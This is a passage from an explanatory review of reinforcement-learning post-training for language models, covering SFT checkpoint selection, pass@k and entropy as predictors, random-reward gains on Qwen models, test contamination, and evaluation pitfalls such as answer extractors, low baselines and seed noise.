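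This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. In their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and still found narrowing. But they sampled up to 1,024 answers, while Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, where a trained model can still be ahead. Qwen2.5 had also probably seen question-and-answer data in pre-training, which might have acted like SFT.

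The two routes also started GRPO from different levels. SFT had already raised pass@32 substantially before GRPO lowered it a little. Direct GRPO raised pass@32 from a lower starting point, but on GSM8K it finished at about the same level as SFT followed by GRPO, so it did not give the finished model a wider range.

Direct GRPO had a clearer advantage outside mathematics. SFT lowered the average score on six general tests by 4 to 8 points, while direct GRPO left it nearly unchanged. The team also tried averaging an SFT update and a GRPO update at every step. This preserved the general scores and gave the highest pass@32 among the methods that used one solution per problem, but its pass@1 was lower than with SFT or GRPO alone.

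### Complete solutions and component skills

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the model can do beforehand, so the question has no general answer. The paper proposes measuring two things for each problem.

**Full-solution support** is how often the model already produces a complete, correct solution. Qu estimates it with pass@k, using the largest k a group's budget allows.

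**Primitive coverage** is how well the model performs each step when the prompt supplies the intermediate result and names the operation. Qu measures it by the success rate on the weakest step, since one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution. If a model performs three steps correctly 99%, 95% and 40% of the time, its coverage is 40%.

The two measurements define three regimes. In the amplification regime, the model does well on both whole problems and individual steps, and reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions more common. In the composition-limited regime, the model can do the steps but rarely combines them, so it may first need easier problems or examples of combined steps. In the acquisition-limited regime, the model does poorly on both and probably needs more mid-training or SFT. If a model solves whole problems but fails the steps, Qu treats this as a sign that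 the test is faulty or that the model is using a shortcut or another method.

Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 47192 gives 71924 and then 01924. Each test problem used two to four operations and included both F and G. Qu gave three small models different supervised training and then ran 150 GRPO updates with three seeds. The table shows pass@1 before and after GRPO, in per cent.

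| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

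After separate training on F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. GRPO then failed to improve the two Qwen models, so mastering the separate operations was not enough. With a hundred examples of combinations, these two models produced some complete solutions, and GRPO made those much more common.

Gemma improved even though its measurements matched those of the Qwen models. Qu then checked the training problems and found that, before GRPO, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for learning to start. A group should therefore measure pass@k on its planned training problems, with its planned sampling settings, as well as on a separate test.

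Full-solution support predicted the results better than primitive coverage did. The models trained on F and then on 300 combinations almost always failed to perform G alone, so their coverage was close to zero. GRPO still improved them, because they could use G inside a longer solution. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show that coverage adds predictive power. Coverage may be mainly useful for suggesting what to do when a model never solves the whole problem. Real mathematics problems are harder to divide into steps, and often have several valid solutions.

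### Choosing a checkpoint after SFT

The SFT checkpoint with the highest pass@1 is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning, though many researchers choose it. Suppose checkpoint A always solves half the training problems and never solves the rest, while checkpoint B solves every problem 40% of the time. A has the higher pass@1, but its answers to any given problem are all right or all wrong, so GRPO gets no training signal. With eight answers per problem, about 98% of B's groups contain both right and wrong answers.

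Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested how often high scores after SFT fail to predict good results after RL. They trained hundreds of models on different amounts and kinds of SFT data, applied GRPO, and averaged the results over seven mathematics tests, using more than a million GPU-hours. Training for eight epochs (passes) on the same SFT data gave a higher SFT score than training for two, but a visibly worse model after GRPO. Training on the shortest solutions also raised the SFT score quickly, perhaps because those solutions resembled what the model already wrote, but the result after GRPO was often worse than with solutions of mixed length.

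Kang and colleagues then compared three ways to predict the ranking after GRPO: pass@1, pass@64, and the loss on held-out SFT examples, which rises when a model overfits its training examples. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
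| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.69 | Not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct | 0.70 | Not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss takes little compute to measure, but it can rank checkpoints only when they were trained on the same kind of data. Pass@64 can also rank checkpoints trained on different datasets. To predict a score rather than a ranking, a group has to run GRPO on a few checkpoints and fit a line through the results. These predictions were less reliable for Mistral. When the number of examples and epochs varied, pass@64 explained only 57% of the variation in final scores, and held-out loss explained 79%.

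The correlations compare checkpoints that descend from one model, so they don't show that researchers can use pass@64 to choose between Llama and Qwen. Kang and colleagues also tried Qwen3-4B-Base but left it out of the correlations. SFT raised that model's score substantially, yet most versions finished GRPO at about the same level, and more epochs of SFT made the final result worse.

### Why coverage matters more than average loss

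Theoretical work gives a reason to expect pass@k to predict the results of further training better than a general measure of model quality does. According to Qu, *The Coverage Principle* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the probability that a pre-trained model assigns to good responses. It shows that coverage, not just average next-token loss, affects how well later training or search can recover those responses. Foster and colleagues (2025) also link a base model's coverage to how efficiently reinforcement learning can explore.

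Models with the same loss can differ in coverage. Suppose each of two problems has one good response. Model A gives each good response a probability of 1 in 100. Model B gives one a probability of almost 1 and the other a probability of 1 in 10,000. Both models have the same loss, an average negative log probability of about 4.6. With 256 samples per problem, A has a 92% chance of producing each good response. B is almost certain to produce the first but has only a 2.5% chance of producing the second. Pass@k measures this difference, so it is a practical estimate of coverage.

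### Entropy as a cheaper check

Sampling 64 or more answers to every problem takes a lot of compute, so some researchers instead measure entropy, the average uncertainty in the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p ln p. It is zero when one token has probability 1 and about 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes entropy screening, combined with monitoring early in the run, as a way to reject overtrained checkpoints before reinforcement learning.

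*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) proposes using entropy to identify checkpoints that may respond poorly to reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for between 1 and 5.8 epochs, then ran 400 steps of GRPO on programming problems with three seeds. More SFT raised the starting pass@1 from 15.1% to 18.7% but cut entropy from 0.227 to 0.120, and the best pass@10 during GRPO fell from 80.6% to 48.1%. They suggest treating a checkpoint as risky if its entropy is below 0.18, and considering stopping a run if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150.

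The gap was much smaller in a more thorough evaluation with 128 answers per problem. After GRPO, pass@10 was 59.7% for the checkpoint with the least SFT and 55.3% for the one with the most. GRPO lowered pass@10 from all five starting points, even for a checkpoint that passed the screen. Aphale and Liu also chose the 0.18 cut-off using the same Qwen runs they used to test it.

Extra SFT did no comparable damage to DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which Aphale and Liu attribute to its higher starting pass@1 of 35% to 41%. With eight answers per problem, more than half the groups give no signal when the success rate is below 8.3%. The most overtrained Qwen checkpoint fell to 2% during GRPO, and at that rate about 85% of groups give no signal. The 8.3% and 85% figures assume that every problem is equally hard for the model. If some problems are easy and others impossible, the share of groups without signal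 can be much higher at the same average success rate.

High entropy doesn't guarantee that a checkpoint will learn. Aphale and Liu tried to restore the entropy of the most overtrained checkpoint with label smoothing, which trains a model to give every token a little probability. Its pass@1 before GRPO rose to 60%, the highest in the study, but its best pass@10 during GRPO was 21.4%, the lowest. Label smoothing had added probability to all tokens, whether or not they could lead to a correct answer.

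Entropy and pass@k can also favour different checkpoints. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared models after too little, moderate and too much SFT. Entropy was 0.281 after too little SFT, 0.184 after moderate SFT and 0.024 after too much. But the model with the highest entropy had the lowest pass@k on MATH-500, at 23.4%, compared with 30.5% after moderate SFT and 27.0% after too much.

### Tests on larger models

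The evidence for these predictors comes from fairly small models. Kang and colleagues tested held-out loss and pass@64 on models of up to 12 billion parameters. Aphale and Liu's larger model had 6.7 billion, and Qu's largest had 1.7 billion. Bansal and colleagues studied models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and found that a higher pass@k before GRPO generally went with a higher pass@k afterwards. Yue and colleagues compared pass@k before and after training at 32 billion parameters, but they did not use the earlier score to predict which checkpoint would improve most.

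The compute required is one obstacle to testing pass@64 on larger reasoning models. At Olmo 3's average of 14,600 tokens per rollout, 64 answers to each of 500 problems would take about 470 million tokens per checkpoint. Kang and colleagues suggest estimating pass@k from fewer samples, but these estimates are least reliable for problems the model almost never solves.

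## Why a result on one model family may fail on another

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewarded each answer with 50% probability, whether or not it was correct. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. A model can evidently improve during reinforcement learning even when the reward carries no information about its answers, so a gain on Qwen alone is weak evidence that a new kind of reward works.

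### Rewards that ignore the right answer

The team kept the training questions and settings fixed and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and each run lasted 300 steps with 16 answers per question.

| Reward | What earns 1 point | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The known right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
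| Incorrect | A majority answer that is known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why rewarding wrong answers might help. Many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them is often mostly sound. The model must also give a readable final answer to earn the reward. Neither reason applies to random rewards, yet scores still rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a random reward was changed from 50% to 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. At 0.1%, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain any reward. The score did not change when there were no rewards at all.

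On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. Correct rewards had a clear lead on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study. The other rewards changed the score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The team repeated the experiment on eight more models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Two OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and false rewards nearly always failed on the four Llama models.

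Part of Qwen's gain may come from an artificially low starting score, as Chandak, Goel and Prabhu have argued. But a low starting score doesn't explain how random rewards could raise it.

### How clipping could strengthen existing habits

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it penalises the answers that weren't rewarded. When rewards are random and most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, and the pushes in each direction cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues think random rewards still work because GRPO's clip term stops the pushes from cancelling completely.

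The clipping threshold is usually 0.2. An answer with a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once that probability exceeds 1.2 times its value at sampling, and an answer with a negative advantage stops lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times that value. Clipping can matter only when the program makes several updates from one batch, because the probabilities have not changed before the first update. Shao and colleagues make eight updates from each batch of 1,024 answers.

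Two tokens from an example in *Reasoning or Memorization?* show how clipping could favour likely answers. The first has a probability of 0.5, so its limits are 0.4 and 0.6. If earlier updates push it to 0.62, a positive random advantage has no effect but a negative one still lowers it, so it tends to fall back. Below 0.4, the reverse happens. The second token has a probability of 0.85, so its limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can reach 1.02, so the clip can correct a large fall but never a rise. Over many updates, this could make the model's most likely tokens even more likely.

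To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. They deleted the clipping term, used the whole batch for a single update, and made the batch small enough to need only one update. Over 650 steps, none of these runs reproduced the gain. But runs without clipping were very unstable, and some improved by chance with other random seeds. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, while the abstract as revised in February 2026 presents clipping bias as the explanation.

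### Code that the model cannot run

Strengthening a model's habit improves its score only if the habit helps it answer correctly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and then predicted the program's output, because it could not run the code. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. The model got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of its answers without code.

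With most of the rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. Random rewards took longer but eventually raised the share to 95.6%. With correct rewards, the share rose at first, then fell as the model became better at solving problems in words. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the model's improvement came from problems where it switched from words to code.

Shao and colleagues then tested whether code caused the improvement. Making Qwen begin every answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the team withheld rewards from answers that contained Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen, but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. Code reasoning therefore explains only part of the improvement.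 The team also found that training made Qwen repeat itself less.

Some other models did worse when they wrote code. A fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 wrote code in 98% of its answers, and got 21.0% of those right, compared with 40.0% of its answers without code. Rewarding this model for formatting or for incorrect answers lowered its score, but giving those rewards only to answers without Python raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively.

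### Signs that Qwen had seen the test

Qwen may have learned its habit of using code from training on questions very similar to the test questions. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, written by one of Shao's co-authors, suggests that Alibaba used MATH questions with the numbers changed. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers, but stopped using code when they retold a problem with a different story. Both results are consistent with this suggestion but don't confirm it.

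*Reasoning or Memorization?* tests for contamination more directly, by giving a model the first 60% of each question and counting how often it completes the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

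Qwen's advantage disappears on the last two tests, which came out after Qwen2.5. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included many of the older questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. That is weaker evidence that it had memorised the answers, because a model that can restore the missing part of a question can then solve it.

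Having seen the questions doesn't prove that random rewards worked by retrieving them. The study therefore built a new test, RandomCalculation, from randomly generated arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. The answers are often long decimals that a model almost never matches exactly, so the correct reward gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the right one. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero. If the right answer is 8,586 and the model is off by 0.4, it scores about 0.8.

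The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step and 700 ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step ones. Performance collapsed when the reward favoured wrong answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* concludes that contamination, rather than mathematical ability, explains the earlier gains. This experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, because RandomCalculation, besides being new to Qwen, tests long, exact arithmetic, where choosing a better method may help much less than on MATH-500. Random rewards might therefore have failed to improve Qwen's score on it even if Qwen had never seen MATH-500.

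### Looking for memorised answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the effects of memorisation inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. During training with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They interpret the Qwen result as a shortcut from the question to a stored answer, which makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

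They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the starting model, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the correct answers. The effect stayed strong through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no such pattern. They could also strengthen or weaken the gain on contaminated tests by scaling the activity of selected neurons in this part of Qwen.

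These interventions are better evidence of a mechanism than test scores alone, but the study treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model may instead have learned a better method for solving some of those questions. On LiveMathBench, the model improved slightly on the same questions whichever reward it received. Yan and colleagues think this reflects better formatting or skills that the model already had.

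Switching to a newer Qwen model may not avoid the problem. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo 2.

### The case against clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment with almost the same settings and got a different result. Runs without clipping often improved, while some with clipping got worse. The clip affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point in training. For typical settings, they calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the clip's correction.

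That calculation compares only the sizes of the two effects, but a small push in a consistent direction can add up over many updates, while random pushes tend to cancel. The runs without clipping are more convincing evidence, and some of those by Shao and colleagues also improved. Clipping may make improvement more likely or training more stable, but random rewards can sometimes raise the score without it.

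Chen and colleagues also tested the idea that clipping helps by making the model more confident. Entropy fell during training with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds, so greater confidence can't be the general cause of the improvement.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that random rewards suit models that are already strong on the training questions. If n of 16 answers are correct, correct rewards would give those answers a total advantage of n(16 − n)/16, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Chen and colleagues define "damage" as the part of this advantage that is lost when rewards are random. The average damage is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct, so a stronger model should train more smoothly.

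This model explains how a strong language model might avoid harm better than it explains why one would improve. The average damage is also 1.75 when only 2 answers are correct. In every case, this damage equals the whole advantage that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards do not favour correct answers on average.

The experiments show that the effect is not unique to Qwen-Math. Chen and colleagues tried a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then dropped sharply when training became unstable around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated too, did not gain as much.

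Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't explain the gains, but they also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the original Llama and the model it imitated. Their result is better evidence that a model's training matters more than its family, because the original Llama got worse with random rewards while a descendant with further training improved.

### Two checkpoints with the same score

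In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B to study how the response to random rewards develops during training. They generated arithmetic word problems from templates and held out 200 for testing, so the model is unlikely to have memorised their answers. Random rewards still produced large gains from some checkpoints, so contamination of a published test can't be the only cause. But OLMo 2's mid-training included similar problems, so the model had already been trained on the method.

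To test whether the quality of the sampled answers decides the outcome, the team trained two checkpoints on the same answers and random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pre-training and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each generated a set of answers, and the team trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination.

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint in training | Accuracy before (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
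|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the pre-training checkpoint from either set of answers, so answer quality can't fully explain the outcome. Answer quality still mattered, because both checkpoints gained more on average from the mid-training answers. The best scores are a poor guide to a typical run. One mid-training run reached 80% with answers from the pre-training checkpoint, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Chen and colleagues' theory concerns models that keep training on their own new answers, so this experiment with fixed answers doesn't refute it.

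The prompt also affected the results. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a later checkpoint that started at 20.5% accuracy. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. With prompts made entirely of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction probably led the model to produce mathematical reasoning that random updates could strengthen, even though there was no problem to solve.

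Mao and colleagues use the term **reachability** for how far further training can improve a checkpoint under fixed conditions. They define it as the highest expected score that any allowed training method can reach within a given budget:

Reach(θ₀) = sup E[J(A(θ₀))]

A checkpoint's reachability is the best score, averaged over random seeds, that any allowed training method can achieve from it. Checkpoints with the same score before training can differ greatly in reachability. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before training, but in their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

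Random rewards can measure part of this potential because they contain no information about which answers are right. If the allowed methods exclude all feedback about correctness, the average gain from random rewards is a lower bound on the improvement those methods can achieve. The average is a fairer measure than the best run, because picking the best run requires knowing the right answers.

Mao and colleagues identify three stages in OLMo 2's training:

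- **Dormant:** after 34 billion tokens, correct rewards added 0.4 points on average and random rewards 0.5.
- **Receptive:** at the end of pre-training, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points to a starting score of 2.5%. Random rewards added 4.3.
- **Autodidactic:** after another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, produced most of this gain.

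The third stage is unstable. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three of them. The timing also depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards brought the model to 97.5% on questions about invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic. OLMo 3 went through the stages in the same order, but SmolLM2-1.7B never reached the third at any tested checkpoint.

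### What a gain on Qwen shows

Several of these explanations can be true at once. If Qwen2.5-Math's training data included MATH questions and close variants solved with code, the model could recall some answers and use a good method to find others, and training with random rewards could make both more common. Clipping may help in some runs without being necessary. Reachability describes which checkpoints respond but doesn't explain how. Mao and colleagues accept that the models may simply have learned to produce correct answers more reliably.

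The evidence doesn't show that any one of these is the only cause. Contamination of published tests can't explain the gains on newly generated problems, and code reasoning can't explain why the incorrect reward still worked without code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

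Testing a method only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B can show that the whole training procedure raises that checkpoint's score, but not that the new reward taught the model anything. For example, a reward that added 25 points on MATH-500 would beat Shao and colleagues' coin-flip reward by less than 4 points. A fair comparison therefore needs a run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings, repeated with several seeds because the results of such runs vary widely.

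Shao and colleagues tested two published methods on different model families, one that trains on majority-vote labels and one that trains on a single problem. Both methods worked well on Qwen models but often failed on Llama and OLMo models.

A failure on Llama can be misleading too. If correct rewards also fail there with the same settings, the model may be too weak at the task for any reward to help. Each family therefore needs a run with correct rewards as well as one with random rewards. The families should also have different training histories, since Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen3 may share contamination. If a new reward clearly beats random rewards on both Qwen3 and Olmo 3, on problems written after both models came out, the gain is unlikely to come from memorised test answers or a behaviour peculiar to Qwen.

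## Measuring the starting model and the gain

The measured gain from training is the model's score after training minus its score before. If a test misses some of the starting model's correct answers but counts the same answers after training, the measured gain includes problems the model could already solve. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems before training and 65% after, but the test misses 15 percentage points of correct answers before training and 2 after. The scores are then 45% and 63%, so the measured gain is 18 points, although the real gain is 5.

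Base models are prone to this error because they have not yet been trained to answer in a fixed format. Reinforcement learning teaches them a format, whether or not it also makes them better at the task.

### Settings that change the score

Changing only the prompt can move a base model's average score from zero to 38.2, as Liu and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The number of worked examples in the prompt also matters. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the usual numbers as five for MMLU and eight for GSM8K. A starting model's score without examples isn't comparable with a published eight-example score.

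A base model also may not stop after answering. After writing "80 km/h", it may invent a question about a cyclist and answer that too. A program that reads the last number in the text will then mark the train problem wrong. Evaluators avoid this by ending generation at a set string, such as "Question:". Reinforcement learning often teaches a model to stop on its own, so omitting this rule mostly lowers the starting score.

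Scores also depend on two sampling settings, temperature and top-p. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's score by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. They recommend finding the best settings for each model, since shared settings can favour one model over another.

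The token limit matters most for models that write long answers. An answer that runs out of tokens scores zero, so the score is the share of answers the model finishes multiplied by its accuracy on those. A model that finishes 60% of its answers and gets 80% of the finished ones right scores 48%. If training raises the share it finishes to 90% without changing its accuracy on finished answers, it scores 72%.

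*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared each of 20 released models with the reasoning model it started from on physics and mathematics problems. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from how often the models finished their answers within the limit. On problems where the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on the same problems.

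But not all of the improvement came from finishing more answers. For 16 of the 20 models, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers within the token limit used in training. All 16 became more accurate on the physics answers they finished. Yang advises comparing a trained model with its starting model at or above the training limit. A shorter limit can also hide a gain. For example, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B finished only 65% of its answers within 2,000 tokens, while its base model finished 98%.

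### Finding the answer in the text

After the model responds, a program called an answer extractor looks for the final answer and compares it with the correct one. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows how much the choice of extractor can matter. Qwen2.5-7B ended its response to a multiple-choice question about speed with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The version that Zeng and colleagues trained gave the same answer but put the B in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes counts the second answer but misses the first.

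Lyu ran four answer extractors from public code on the same responses to 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test. The measured gain was 30.6 points with each of the two that read only boxed answers, and 1.0 with one that also reads letters in the text. The fourth, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:", showed a loss of 1.8. Lyu's own extractor, which accepts an answer in a box or clearly stated in the text, showed a gain of 9.8. That was still too high, because the extractor missed some of the base model's answers.

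Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's. Answer format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. The share was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses instead.

The problem was much smaller in mathematics. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, models put at least 96% of their readable answers in a box both before and after training, so extractors that read only boxes made almost no difference. Lyu's result therefore bears mainly on claims that mathematical training improves other subjects, such as the MMLU gains that Zeng and colleagues reported. It does not show how much of those gains came from formatting, because Lyu used different prompts and did not repeat their evaluation. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, the base model already boxed nearly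 every answer when asked, and only about 2% of the gain came from the format.

Multiple-choice tests can also be scored without an extractor. Marin's *Evaluation Overview* describes scoring a model by the probability it gives each option. If the right option has a probability of 0.02 and the other three have 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, the right one has half the total. This method suits base models but doesn't let them work through the problem before answering.

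### Low starting scores in published papers

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers. Their essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, compares those scores with Alibaba's official figures for the same models or with the standardised measurements by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers the starting score was much too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the official or standardised figure for its starting model.

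*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Training with random rewards raised the score to 70.8%, a gain of 21.4 points over the first starting score but only 6.5 over the second. The gain from correct rewards likewise shrinks from 29.1 points to 14.2. A low starting score exaggerates the gain from training, but it doesn't distort the comparison between the two rewards, which still differ by 7.7 points because Shao and colleagues measured both trained models in the same way.

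A reader of the essay objected that the smaller gains mix scores from two test setups. A better setup might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, leaving the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting every model in one setup would be better, but as far as they knew, the trained weights were not public. They made the narrower argument that if better test settings can raise accuracy without any training, a similar rise after reinforcement learning is not good evidence of better reasoning. They had also acknowledged that some official Qwen scores used worked examples while the trained models were tested without them, but argued that training should at least beat prompting alone.

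The objection is sound, so the 6.5 points above do not measure the effect of random rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues make the missing comparison for other models by testing both versions in the same setup. The table shows scores averaged over ten runs for AIME and three for MATH-500.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start)** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
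| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (start)** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the base model on MATH-500. Oat-Zero, the model from Liu and colleagues, gained about 13 points in this setup, averaged over the five tests they used. They measured the same gain over the starting model without a template. Most models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, improved little or not at all, though DeepScaleR was the exception.

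A standard setup can still understate a base model's ability. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-1.5B at 3.3% on MATH-500 and its instruct version at 57.5%. With Lyu's prompts, the same base model nearly always reached the token limit, so the 3.3% may partly reflect a failure to stop generating.

### Seeds and small tests

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each one is worth 100/30, or about 3.3 percentage points. A ten-point gain is three more correct answers.

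The random seed used for sampling can easily change that many. Over 20 seeds, Hochlehnert and colleagues saw scores on AIME 2024 vary by up to 15 points. In their standardised runs, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7 with a standard deviation of 4.8. Even without any training in between, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2, or 6.8 points. Comparing averages of ten runs each cuts this standard error to about 2.1 points. Open-RS3's one-point lead over its starting model is well within this noise, while DeepScaleR's 8.3-point lead is more than three times the standard error.

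Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten seeds for tests this small and evaluating both models on the same hardware and software. One model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even after averaging over seeds.

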